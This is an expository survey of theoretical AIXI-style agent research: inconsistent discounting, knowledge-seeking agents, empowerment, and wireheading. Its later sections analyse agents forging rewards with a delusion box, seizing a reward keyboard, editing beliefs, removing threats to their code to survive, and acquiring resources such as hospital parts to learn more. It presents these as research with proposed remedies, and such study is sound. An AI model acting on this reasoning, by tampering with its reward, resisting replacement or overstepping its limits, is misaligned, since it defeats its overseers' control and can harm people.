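An agent with inconsistent preferences could follow its original plan anyway, or it could take its future changes of mind into account. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, define three types of agent:

- A **resolute** agent follows the plan that was best at the start.
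- A **naive** agent takes the first step of whatever plan looks best now, without asking whether it will follow the rest.
- A **sophisticated** agent takes the action that is best given what it will actually do later.

Their example is a gym membership. Buying it gives a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits 30, one step after another. The agent can go home for a reward of 0 instead of buying or exercising. With hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the full plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start. Once the agent has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so it would rather go home.

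In a second example, from Lattimore and Hutter, the agent can take a reward of 4 immediately, or take 1 and then choose between 3 immediately and 1 followed by 3. The first self weights the three steps 2, 1 and 2, and the second self weights the last two steps 3 and 1. The second self takes the immediate 3, which is worth 9 to it, over waiting, which is worth 6.

| Agent | At the gym | Value to the first self | Second example | Value to the first self |
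|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Buys and exercises | 1 | 1, then 1, then 3 | 9 |
| Naive | Buys and goes home | −1 | 1, then 3 | 5 |
| Sophisticated | Goes home | 0 | 4 | 8 |

In both examples the sophisticated agent avoids the naive agent's loss, but its first self would still give up as much as one unit of value to bind its later selves. Lattimore and Hutter compare this to a recovering alcoholic who pours away their alcohol in the morning because temptation will be stronger in the evening. An agent that could rewrite its own code might bind itself by overwriting its later discount vectors.

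With geometric discounting, all three types behave like an ordinary optimal agent. A resolute agent in effect replaces its matrix with a consistent one, because all its later selves use the first vector. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) applies this approach to deep reinforcement learning. Its agents optimize hyperbolic and other discount functions as judged at time zero, using policies that depend on the time as well as the state. Moghimi and colleagues report that these agents outperform an earlier hyperbolic discounting method on Atari games. That method's policies did not depend on the time, and it was time-inconsistent.

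Inconsistency also makes it harder to infer an agent's goals from its behavior. Skalse and Abate studied noisy versions of the three types, which choose better actions more often but sometimes err. They proved that even unlimited observation of such an agent generally doesn't reveal enough about its rewards to determine the right policy under a different discount function.

Suppose the rewards in the gym example for buying, exercising and enjoying the benefits were 1, −1 and 0 instead of −1, −16 and 30. A naive hyperbolic agent would still value buying at 1 and exercising at −1, so it would behave the same way and make the same errors. But a geometric agent with factor 0.9 should exercise under the original rewards and go home under the new ones. The problem could affect systems that learn human preferences from behaviour, if people discount hyperbolically.

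### Equilibrium among future selves

Lattimore and Hutter model a sophisticated agent as a game with one player per time step, each of whom chooses only that step's action. A policy is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if, after every possible history, no player would gain by changing its own action while the others kept theirs. They prove that such a policy exists for every discount matrix if there are finitely many actions and observations and rewards in the distant future carry little weight.

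In a game with a last step, working backwards from the last player gives an equilibrium. For an endless game, the proof sets all rewards after step $n$ to zero, solves the resulting game, and lets $n$ grow. Some sequence of these solutions agrees on longer and longer histories, and its limit is an equilibrium of the full game.

In the postponement example, an equilibrium prevents the worst outcome. If the game ends at step $n$, the last self moves up. The self before it waits, because the reward will be larger at the next step. The one before that moves up, because waiting would bring nothing within its two-step horizon. The selves alternate like this back to the start, so the solution depends on whether $n$ is odd or even. The endless game therefore has two equilibria. The agent collects 1/2 at step 1 in one and 2/3 at step 2 in the other.

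The first self prefers the second equilibrium, but it gains by waiting only if the next self will move up. Lattimore and Hutter left open how the selves should choose between equilibria and considered this another reason to use consistent discounting. Skalse and Abate found a related difficulty with hyperbolic agents. Averaging the action probabilities of two sophisticated policies may not produce a sophisticated policy.

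There may also be no single discount vector under which an equilibrium policy maximizes expected reward. In the example where the sophisticated agent takes the 4, suppose the tempting reward of 3 at the second choice falls to 1. The second self now prefers to wait for the final 3, so the first self passes up the 4 to get its favourite sequence, 1, 1, 3. The agent switches between these two options because a third option, which it takes in neither case, got worse. A single discount vector would rank the two options the same way in both cases.

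Lattimore and Hutter proved the result by combining both versions in one environment, where chance decides which one the agent faces. The result removes the basis for AIXI's top Legg-Hutter score, because the proof that AIXI scores highest requires a policy that maximizes a single expected sum.

### Finding an equilibrium

Recent work studies how to compute equilibria, which can be difficult even in small problems. Suppose doing a chore gives a reward of −1 immediately and 2.8 one step later. With hyperbolic weights, doing it now is worth −1 + 1.4 = 0.4, and leaving it for the next step is worth −0.5 + 0.93 = 0.43. Each self would therefore rather leave the chore to the next self if the agent always does it at the first opportunity, but would rather do it now if the agent never does it. So no deterministic rule that depends only on whether the chore is done can be an equilibrium.

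Lattimore and Hutter's theorem still holds because their policies can use the whole history, so the selves can take turns doing the chore at odd and even steps. They can also randomize. If every self does the chore with a probability of about 65%, none gains by changing its action.

*Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (Cao and Wang, 2026) proves that randomized equilibria exist in a broad class of problems with infinitely many states and unbounded rewards. The proof adds a bonus for randomness, which makes the agent's choices change smoothly with their values, and then shrinks the bonus to zero.

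They also studied policy iteration, which repeatedly updates each self's choice in response to the previous round's policy. If the agent discounts the future strongly enough, policy iteration converges to the unique equilibrium of the problem with the bonus. Under weak discounting, it can alternate between two policies forever, even when there is only one equilibrium. This can happen in the chore example without the bonus, because the best response to "always do it" is to wait, and the best response to "never do it" is to do it now.

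An agent that must also learn its environment faces a harder problem. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) describes progress on learning equilibria in continuous time as very limited.

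## Replacing reward with knowledge

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) replaces AIXI's goal of maximizing reward with the goal of exploring its world as fully as possible. The agent keeps AIXI's hypotheses and planning, and differs only in the quantity it maximizes. Orseau objected that AIXI depends on a "teacher" who defines its tasks by handing out rewards. In the journal version (Orseau, 2014), he suggested that this dependence makes AIXI an incomplete definition of a generally intelligent agent.

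### Surprise in a deterministic world

Orseau's first agents look for percepts to which the mixture assigns low probability. One version gives a history $h$ the utility $-\xi(h)$, and another uses $-\log_2 \xi(h)$, the history's surprise in bits.

In a deterministic world, surprise is a good measure of learning, because each hypothesis predicts exactly one next observation, so the mixture can be uncertain only where the hypotheses disagree. Suppose eight deterministic hypotheses are equally likely. If the agent looks left, four predict a wall and four predict a door. If it looks right, one predicts a wall and seven predict a door. Looking left has an expected surprise of 1 bit and will refute four hypotheses whatever the agent sees. Looking right has an expected surprise of 0.54 bits and will most likely refute only one.

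Orseau proved that the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of horizon functions. This is consistent with Lattimore and Hutter's proof that no deterministic policy can achieve strong asymptotic optimality for reward under computable discounting. Orseau's result concerns value measured in knowledge, so the agent can keep testing an action forever even if it loses reward, because that loss does not reduce the value.

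### Why noise captures the agent

If the hypotheses can be stochastic, a percept may surprise the agent without teaching it anything. In the interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau said the 2011 agent might stare at a detuned television forever.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, solved this problem by rewarding changes in the agent's beliefs. Their agent, KL-KSA, takes its name from the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution $p$ is from another, $q$:

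$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Let $w(\cdot\mid h)$ be the weights of the hypotheses after history $h$. The value of a policy up to step $m$ is the expected divergence of the later weights from the present ones:

$$V^{\pi}_{\mathrm{IG}}(h_{<t}) \;=\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\xi}\Bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(w(\cdot\mid h_{1:m})\,\big\|\,w(\cdot\mid h_{<t})\bigr)\Bigr].$$

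BayesExp uses this expected information gain to decide when to explore, as does the Inq agent of Cohen and colleagues. KL-KSA always maximizes it.

An agent might choose between flipping a coin that it knows to be fair and pulling a lever that it has never tried. The lever pays out with probability 0.9 under one hypothesis and 0.1 under another, and both hypotheses are equally likely. The expected surprise of the next result is the expected information gain plus the noise that would remain if the agent knew the right hypothesis.

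| Next action | Expected surprise (bits) | Noise | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss the fair coin | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Pull the lever for the first time | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Pull it again after one payout | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Pull it again after two payouts | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.03 |

A surprise seeker that looks one step ahead is at first indifferent between the lever and the coin. After a single payout it prefers the coin, and it may never return to the lever because the coin always offers one bit of surprise. KL-KSA pulls the lever until it expects more information from another source. Orseau expected it to move between sources in this way and not become a "monomaniac agent".

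Information gain can also be defined as the fall in the entropy of the weights, which measures the agent's uncertainty. The two definitions agree on average but can differ for a single percept. After one payout, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. If the next pull pays nothing, they return to 0.5 each, so the entropy rises by 0.53 bits, while the divergence of the new weights from the old is 0.74 bits. Leike notes that a reward seeker's value changes by at most 1 per step, while an information seeker's value has no such limit.

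Whether KL-KSA treats an outcome as noise or knowledge depends on how the designer divides the hypotheses. Suppose a sealed envelope contains the result of a coin toss. With a single hypothesis under which the envelope shows heads half the time, opening it is worth 0 bits. With one hypothesis for heads and another for tails, opening it is worth 1 bit. Both versions make the same predictions, so AIXI would act the same under either, but KL-KSA would not.

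### Learning about actions not taken

AIXI's predictions become accurate for the policy it follows. KL-KSA also learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, as Orseau and colleagues proved. The reason becomes clear when the value is written in an equivalent form:

$$V^{\pi}_{\mathrm{IG}}(h_{<t}) \;=\; \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w(\nu\mid h_{<t})\;\mathrm{KL}_m\bigl(\nu^{\pi}\,\|\,\xi^{\pi}\mid h_{<t}\bigr).$$

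Here $\mathrm{KL}_m$ compares the percepts that $\nu$ predicts up to step $m$ with those that the mixture predicts, if the agent follows $\pi$.

1. No term in the sum is negative, and one of them belongs to the true environment $\mu$. The mixture's prediction error for any policy $\pi$ is therefore at most $V^{\pi}_{\mathrm{IG}}$ divided by the weight of $\mu$.
2. With probability 1, the weight of $\mu$ does not sink to zero.
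3. If even the most informative plan promises almost nothing, the error must be small for every plan. For example, if $\mu$ has weight 0.01 and the best plan is worth 0.0001 bits, no plan's prediction error exceeds 0.01 bits.

If the prior has finite entropy, the value of the best plan goes to zero for the same reason that Inq's exploration does. The exception is an agent that keeps postponing its experiments, as one with a moving horizon might.

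Accurate prediction here means matching the true environment's probabilities. In a random environment, an agent that has learned these probabilities perfectly still cannot be certain how the next coin toss will land.

### Conditions on the prior

Orseau and colleagues defined KL-KSA for any countable class of environments and any prior, but if the prior has infinite entropy, there is no finite total of information for the agent to exhaust. AIXI's prior has infinite entropy because its weights shrink too slowly as hypotheses become more complex.

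An agent that adds up all future information gains cannot rank two plans if both totals are infinite. This can happen with a lever whose payout rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Pulling it 100 times yields about 2.7 bits about the rate, 10,000 pulls yield 6.0 bits, and a million yield 9.4. The total grows without limit, so pulling the lever at every step and pulling it at every second step both yield infinite information. Leike lists two remedies, which are to discount future information or to choose a prior with finite entropy. Only discounting works for an agent that seeks surprise, because every toss of a coin supplies another bit of surprise even if the agent knows the coin is fair.

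A surprise-seeking agent can also choose the wrong action when its prior is a semimeasure, whose probabilities can add up to less than 1. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives an example with two equally likely environments and two buttons. The first button shows 0 in one environment and 1 in the other, but nine times out of ten the interaction ends before anything appears. The second shows 0 in both environments, and the interaction ends half the time. Only pressing the first button can reveal which environment the agent is in. Without rescaling the probabilities, the agent scores the first button at 0.43 bits and the second at 0.5, so it presses the second. Rescaling the percept probabilities to add up to 1 changes the scores to 1 bit and 0 bits.

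### Traps

Orseau and colleagues also showed that KL-KSA avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. An agent whose goal was to predict everything correctly might enter a trap on purpose, because its predictions would be perfect where every action has the same result. KL-KSA assigns no value to being in a trap because it would learn nothing there.

This protection weakens when the agent is unsure whether a trap exists. Suppose it believes with probability 0.91 that pulling the right lever gives reward 0 and leaves it with nothing more to observe, and with probability 0.09 that the lever gives reward 1 every time. Pulling the lever would tell the agent which is true, an expected gain of 0.44 bits. If the agent can learn another 5 bits elsewhere, pulling the lever first has an expected total of 0.44 + 0.09 × 5 = 0.89 bits, and pulling it last has an expected total of 5.44 bits. A patient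 agent therefore learns everything else first, then pulls the lever to gain the remaining 0.44 bits.

AIXI with a dogmatic prior would never run this test. The threat would make KL-KSA delay the test only until it ran out of safer information, and would not deter it at all if the inescapable place kept providing new information.

### Experiments

Orseau and colleagues report that KL-KSA behaved as expected in various toy experiments. Aslanides and colleagues later compared it with both surprise seekers in their gridworlds, measuring how much of the maze each agent explored.

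In the first setup, the agents knew everything about the maze except where the reward tile was. Once an agent found the tile, its payouts were the only remaining source of randomness, so the surprise seekers stayed there. KL-KSA had nothing left to learn, so all actions were equally good and it wandered at random, which led it to explore slightly more of the maze.

In the second setup, the agents did not know the layout either. All three explored more, and KL-KSA did considerably better than the others. In one run it found the reward tile by step 36, ignored it, and had discovered more than 90% of the maze by step 440. It kept gaining information from tiles it had already visited because it estimated a separate payout rate for each one.

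A designer can also build a noise source that traps a surprise seeker. A tile that shows one of 256 equally likely symbols provides 8 bits of surprise per step, while seeing which of the four adjacent tiles are walls can provide at most 4 bits. The logarithmic version is also awkward to approximate, because the planner requires a known range of utilities and surprise has no upper limit. Aslanides and colleagues had to choose an arbitrary cap.

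### No reward signal to seize

An agent that maximizes reward may do best by taking control of whatever produces the reward. Replacing reward with information removes this danger. In the interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau argued that knowledge cannot be faked in this way, because the agent already knows anything it could plant in its own environment. He thought knowledge seeking might be the only non-trivial goal with this property, but he was not certain. The property matters most when an agent faces a delusion box, which lets it overwrite its own percepts. The argument applies to KL-KSA but not to the surprise seekers, which fixate on noise. Orseau was willing to call this fixation a form of self-delusion.

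However, KL-KSA's goal does not account for harm to people. If a harmless experiment and a deadly one would yield the same number of bits, the agent is indifferent between them, and one extra bit would make it choose the deadly one. It also ignores how important the information is, so it prefers 10 bits about the arrangement of some pebbles to the 1 bit that would settle whether a drug works. Operators cannot correct these priorities with rewards, because the agent treats a reward as just another percept.

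### Does curiosity lead to power-seeking?

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) makes the stronger claim that universal agents seek power even when it brings no extra reward, and that this danger extends to an AI scientist motivated only by curiosity.

Empowerment measures an agent's control over its future as the most information its actions can carry about later states. An agent with four actions has 2 bits of empowerment if they lead to four distinguishable outcomes, and 0 bits if they all lead to the same outcome.

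Self-AIXI is a variant of AIXI that learns by predicting its own actions. Let $\zeta$ be this prediction and $\pi^*$ the optimal policy. Hayashi and Takahashi add a term to Self-AIXI's choice rule that is meant to draw $\zeta$ toward $\pi^*$. They show that an approximate measure, variational empowerment, equals true empowerment minus the divergence between $\pi^*$ and $\zeta$. As the agent learns, the divergence goes to zero and the approximate measure reaches its maximum. They conclude that a universal agent maximizes empowerment.

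This conclusion does not follow, because the maximum is taken over approximations to a given amount of control, not over the situations the agent could bring about. An agent locked in a cell where no action has any effect can learn to predict its own behaviour perfectly. This brings the divergence to zero and variational empowerment to its maximum, which in the cell is 0 bits, and nothing in the derivation gives the agent a reason to leave.

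The added term is also a weak foundation. Setting its coefficient to zero gives the original Self-AIXI, and Hayashi and Takahashi note that the term can drop out when the optimal policy is deterministic, as AIXI's is. They describe the coefficient as positive in some places and negative in another. With a positive sign, the rule as printed penalizes actions that the optimal policy favours more than the agent's prediction does, the opposite of what it is meant to do.

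Curiosity and empowerment are also different quantities. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018), a survey of drives that do not depend on external reward, defines knowledge seeking by the information that future sensor values carry about the environment. Empowerment concerns the information that actions carry about the future. An agent at a familiar panel of 16 buttons, each of which lights a different lamp, has 4 bits of empowerment but nothing to learn, while one looking through a fixed window at an unknown landscape can learn a lot without controlling anything. In Hayashi and Takahashi's illustration, the choice is between two regions, and the one with more actions also offers more information, so the example does not separate the two motives.

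A more modest version of their concern does hold for KL-KSA, because control is often useful for learning. Suppose the agent can read one new dial per step, and each dial gives 1 bit. It could instead spend three steps building an instrument that reads four new dials per step. Over ten steps, reading the dials directly yields 10 bits, while building the instrument first yields 28. Building first yields more over any period of five steps or more. The calculation is the same if the agent takes the parts from a hospital, because it counts only the information gained. Staying in operation is also useful, since an agent that has been shut down learns nothing.

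How often such acquisitions benefit the agent depends on the environment, and Hayashi and Takahashi present no experiments that would help estimate it. With a finite-entropy prior, the incentive to acquire more fades as the agent runs out of things to learn, but the agent then has no reason to give back what it has taken.

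## Letting the agent tamper with its inputs and rewards

In AIXI's formula, the agent can only read its percepts. A real agent's sensors and reward channel are physical devices, which a capable agent may find a way to alter. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) models this possibility with a delusion box and argues that three of four universal agents would use it to deceive themselves. Later researchers looked for goals that make such tampering pointless.

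### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau split the environment into an inner environment and a box between it and the agent's sensors. One part of each action acts on the inner environment, and the other is a program that the box applies to the inner environment's output before the agent sees it. At first the box passes everything through unchanged.

The agent does not know in advance that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to believe a box exists, with as much confidence as their arguments require. They call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", and most are not theorems.

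The reward-maximizing agent programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Let $p$ be its probability that the box exists and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box gives an expected average reward of at least $p$. Not using it gives at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, because the reward could be as high as 1 if the box doesn't exist. The agent therefore uses the box when $p > 1/(2-\bar r)$. For $\bar r = 0.6$, this threshold is about 0.71.

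The goal-seeking agent gets a one-time utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached a goal, halved for each step of delay. Suppose one forged observation would satisfy the goal immediately, while actually reaching the goal takes five steps. The agent uses the box if $p$ exceeds $2^{1-5}$, or about 6%. The argument requires only that forging the evidence takes fewer steps than reaching the goal.

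The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it predicts its next observation correctly. A predictor makes roughly $-\log_2 w$ errors before it settles on a hypothesis with weight $w$. If the true environment has weight $2^{-1000}$ and all environments with a box have a combined weight of $2^{-20}$, the agent makes about 20 errors before it concludes that there is a box, but about 1,000 before it learns the environment. It therefore programs the box to print a predictable sequence and stops observing the world.

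The 2011 surprise-seeking version of the knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from the delusion box, because observations it planted itself teach it nothing about the inner environment. Ring and Orseau argue this for an agent that already knows the true environment, and conclude only that it will not use the box "consistently". They expect the learning agent to behave similarly. Noise cannot distract the agent because their hypotheses are deterministic.

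### From maximizing reward to surviving

In a second setup, the environment can also read and overwrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau compare the reward maximizer with a survival agent, whose utility is 1 whenever its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. They argue that the two behave identically if three conditions hold:

- The agent already knows its environment.
- The only possible replacement for its code is a "simpleton" program that always takes the same action and sets the reward to 0.
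- The box can forge the reward while leaving the rest of the observation intact, so the agent can still see threats.

The reward maximizer then receives 1 exactly when its code is intact, so the two utility functions are the same. This is close to a proof for the special case, but Ring and Orseau only suggest that real learning agents would behave similarly.

Once the box supplies the maximum reward, the agent can gain more only by surviving longer. Suppose the maximum is 1 per step, the agent counts rewards over 100 steps, and at each step there is a 1% chance that someone permanently replaces its code before the reward arrives. If the agent does nothing, it expects a total reward of about 63. If it can remove the threat in five steps while the box keeps supplying the maximum reward, it expects about 95.

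The prediction seeker also tries to survive, but letting in enough information to notice threats will cause prediction errors. Depending on its goal, the goal seeker might first find a safe place and then use the box, or it might pursue the goal without the box if that is less dangerous. The knowledge seeker has to survive in order to learn, but survival alone gives it no utility, so Ring and Orseau argue that it does not reduce to a survival agent.

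### Optimal for the signal

AIXI's optimality theorems still hold when the environment contains a delusion box. Such an environment is in AIXI's class, and AIXI still has the highest expected reward in the mixture. If it uses the box, it correctly predicts that the box will give a reward of 1, and its gap from the optimal value is zero. But the theorems only concern the reward signal the agent receives, so an optimal agent can still be useless for the task its designers meant that signal to measure.

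A stronger optimality guarantee can make tampering more likely. If the box stays within reach, the optimal value is 1, and the value achieved by a strongly asymptotically optimal agent such as Inq must approach it. The agent therefore has to tamper unless it can get close to 1 without tampering. AIXI, by contrast, might stop exploring before it discovers the box.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* argues that no amount of evidence can let an agent distinguish the reward message from what it refers to, because no observation can refute the hypothesis that sending the reward was itself what satisfied the designers.

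Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent avoids testing that hypothesis. Suppose it has two equally likely models. In the first, its reward depends on satisfying its operators. In the second, it depends on a number typed at a keyboard. Honest work gives a reward of 0.7 in either model, while seizing the keyboard gives 0 in the first and 1 in the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, an ordinary Bayesian agent values seizing the keyboard once, and continuing only if it works, at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.7) = 0.815. It tries because this is more than the 0.7 from honest work. The pessimistic agent values the same plan at its worst case, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so it keeps working. This result requires a pessimism threshold high enough that the agent still considers the first model.

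### Utility over a world model

A designer could also replace the reward with a different goal. Wyeth and Hutter extended AIXI to any continuous utility function of the history. This does not solve the problem by itself, because the box can forge the percepts in the history. The history also contains the agent's actions, so the utility function could penalize tampering, but only if the designer knew which actions to penalize.

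Hibbard (2011) proposed in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the agent first infer a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then compute utility from the state of that model. In one example, the environment contains a switch that takes a new random position every four steps. The agent scores 1 whenever its previous action matches the switch's position, and it can override what its sensor shows.

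If the score depended on the sensor, the agent would make the sensor show whatever the agent guessed and score 1 every time. Hibbard's agent instead computes its score from the switch in its model. It averages 0.875 if it watches the switch, because it can predict three positions out of four and guess the fourth, but only 0.5 if it permanently overrides the sensor, because it then has to guess every position. It therefore leaves the sensor alone. A second example gives the same result for a variable that the agent never observes directly.

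In both examples the agent needs accurate information to score well. Hibbard acknowledges that two examples do not prove a broad class of agents will avoid self-delusion. In a deterministic environment, an agent that has learned an accurate model no longer needs its sensors and so has no reason to protect them. The designer must also describe the goal before the agent has learned its model, so a description such as "John Smith is healthy" may match nothing in that model.

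*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) generalizes the argument by dividing the state of the world into an inner state and the state of the agent's delusion. If utility depends only on the inner state, delusion adds no value. But a utility function over world states can still reward delusion. For example, it could assign utility to what the reward sensor displays, since the sensor is part of the world.

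### Tampering with beliefs

Researchers often call tampering with one's own reward "wireheading", after experiments in which rats stimulated their own brains through electrodes. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with that function's inputs, as an agent does when it uses a delusion box. The paper analyses both with causal diagrams. An agent can gain from influencing a quantity only if that quantity lies on a causal path from its actions to its reward. The absence of such a path therefore rules out an incentive to influence the quantity, but the presence of one doesn't prove that the incentive exists.

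Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, used similar diagrams for versions of AIXI whose actions can reach some of their own internal parts. They identified six targets:

| Target | Effect of tampering | When the agent may gain |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | The signal shows the maximum | Its actions can reach the signal |
| Reward function | Every input earns the maximum | Its actions can reach the function |
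| Observation signal | The agent sees the best-paid observation | Reward depends on observations |
| Observation function | Every state looks like the best-paid one | Reward depends on observations |
| Belief | The agent stores the best-paid belief | Reward depends on beliefs |
| Belief-update rule | All evidence supports that belief | Reward depends on beliefs |

Hibbard's repair may not cover the last two targets. For example, a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no dirt can cover its camera. If it earns reward for believing that there is no dirt, covering the camera does not help, but editing the belief in its memory might.

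Whether an agent would tamper with its own beliefs depends on how it evaluates plans. An agent that maximizes utility as calculated from its future beliefs has a reason to edit them. If it instead judges the plan with its present model, it predicts that editing its beliefs would leave a dirty room dirty, so it sees no benefit. Majha and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether an agent that updates by Bayes' rule would have any ability or incentive to manipulate its beliefs.

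Majha and colleagues also ran simulations, building on a demonstration in which Aslanides let an approximation of AIXI step on a tile that set its reward to the maximum. They added tiles for tampering with the reward function, the observation signal and the observation function, but did not test belief tampering. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently used the tiles, while more limited planners sometimes missed them. In the original demonstration, the tile gives a reward of about $10^{16}$, far more than anything else in the maze, so the simulations illustrate the incentive but provide little evidence of how strong it must be for an agent to tamper.

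### Value reinforcement learning

Hibbard's agent needs someone to write its utility function. Everitt and Hutter's alternative, value reinforcement learning, lets the agent learn the function from rewards but restricts its actions so that it cannot gain by forging rewards.

The agent has two kinds of belief. $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability that it will observe reward $r$ in state $s$, taking any tampering into account. $C(u)$ is the probability that $u$ is the true utility function, and it implies a probability $C(r \mid s)$ that the true utility of state $s$ is $r$.

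Treating rewards as evidence does not help by itself. After a reward $r$ in state $s$, the agent keeps only the utility functions with $u(s)=r$. The expected utility of an action is therefore just its expected reward. Everitt and Hutter prevent tampering by allowing an action only if

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

for every reward $r$ and every state $s$ that the action might lead to.

In their chess example, the agent gives probability 2/3 to a utility function that assigns −1 to losing and 1/3 to one that assigns +1. Both assign 0 to a neutral position. An unrestricted agent loses on purpose and forges a reward of 1. That reward rules out the first utility function, so the agent assigns this plan a value of 1.

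The restriction forbids the forgery because the agent would be certain to observe a reward of 1 but assigns only a 1/3 probability to 1 being the correct reward for losing. Losing without tampering is allowed, but its value is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

Everitt and Hutter proved that the value of any permitted action is

$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s).$$

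The observed reward does not appear in this formula, so the agent gains nothing by forging it. The agent can still learn from the rewards it receives, but it cannot choose an action to shift its average belief about the true utility function.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent takes one action and receives one reward. Everitt and Hutter left longer interactions open.
- $B$ and $C$ agree in every state without tampering.
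- At least one action satisfies the restriction.
- To rule out direct incentives for delusion, no utility function in the class may reward the signal itself.

The restriction also permits some tampering. In the neutral position, the agent could fix its reward signal at 0, because it already expects a reward of 0 there. Everitt and Hutter assume that an agent without an incentive to tamper will not do so by accident.

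They tested the idea in a toy model with 20 states and ten possible utility functions. The reward maximizer always chose a state with a forged maximum reward. Under most settings, the restriction left the other agent with only actions that involved no tampering. Two well-chosen untampered states were enough to recover $C$ from $B$.

### Corrupted reward channels

Rewards can also be wrong because of faulty sensors or software bugs. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) models all such errors with a corruption function, which converts each state's true reward into the reward the agent observes. The paper measures regret in true reward.

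One of their examples is a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower. The table adds illustrative numbers and a second, mirrored world.

| Room | Observed reward | True reward | True reward in the mirrored world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Hall | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A robot that maximizes observed reward stays in the shower and loses 0.8 true reward per step compared with staying in the kitchen. Treating the observed reward as evidence of the true reward may not help. If the robot assigns a 10% probability to the shower's true reward being 0 and a 90% probability to the sensor being correct, it expects 0.9 there and still chooses the shower. The sensor reading is the same under both hypotheses, so further visits never raise the 10%.

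In the mirrored world, a different corruption function produces the same observed rewards, so any policy behaves the same way in both worlds. Its average true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1. The best policies for the separate worlds earn 0.8 and 1, a total of 1.8, so the policy's two regrets add up to 0.8 and at least one is 0.4 or more. Splitting time equally between the kitchen and the shower gives a regret of exactly 0.4 in each world. The worst policy has a regret of 0.8.

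The no-free-lunch theorem generalizes this argument. If every reward function and every corruption function is possible, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half as large as that of the policy with the highest worst-case regret.

Limiting the corruption does not always solve the problem. Everitt and colleagues constructed environments with no traps, many high-reward states and at most two corrupt states. In these environments, both the reward maximizer and, for almost all priors, the agent that treats reward as evidence can still have an average regret of $1-1/n$, where $n$ is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, this is 0.99.

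### Decoupled data

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only while in that state, so it has no other data to check a falsely high reward from a corrupt state against. Decoupled data let the agent learn about one state while in another. For example, a robot in the kitchen could ask someone how valuable it is to stand in the shower.

| Robot's location | Reading for kitchen | Reading for hall | Reading for shower |
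|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Hall | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Shower | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the robot knows that at most one location corrupts its readings, it can trust the majority in each column. It learns that the shower is worth 0, so it stays in the kitchen.

Suppose at most $q$ states corrupt the readings. Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent can learn every true reward in finite expected time if it can read each state's reward from a state known to be safe, or from more than $2q$ states. The agent that treats reward as evidence then has sublinear regret. The proof also assumes finitely many states and no traps. With 25 states, four actions and at most five expected steps between any two states, its time bound is about 330 billion steps.

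Everitt and colleagues expect that stories about human values, or human evaluations given in a safe laboratory, could meet the condition, but that watching a person act may not, because it mostly provides information about nearby states. They also assume that the agent knows which state it is in and that the corruption function never changes. They leave open the case where the agent's actions change the corruption, as with a delusion box. The theorem therefore applies more directly to faulty sensors than to deliberate tampering.

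Without decoupled data, an agent can limit its losses by quantilization, which means choosing randomly among all states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. Suppose that good states are common, that the agent can stay in any state, and that at most 0.1% of states are corrupt. A suitable threshold then keeps the average regret below about 0.06.

Everitt and colleagues tested this on a 5 × 5 grid with one corrupt tile. With four good tiles, the standard algorithm Q-learning earned a true reward of 0.01 per step, while a quantilizer using the theoretical threshold earned 0.77. With only one good tile, the same quantilizer earned 0.05, because good states were no longer common.

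### When tampering is not optimal

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) proved that tampering is always better than working if a tampering action is available in every state and always gives a reward of 1, while no honest action gives more than some $r_{\text{task}} < 1$ on average. Tampering then beats any honest action by at least $1-r_{\text{task}}$. With a discount factor of 0.9 and $r_{\text{task}}=0.8$, tampering forever gives a total discounted reward of 10, while working for one step and then tampering forever gives at most 0.8 + 9 = 9.8. This makes Ring and Orseau's argument about the reward maximizer rigorous for an agent that knows the delusion box exists.

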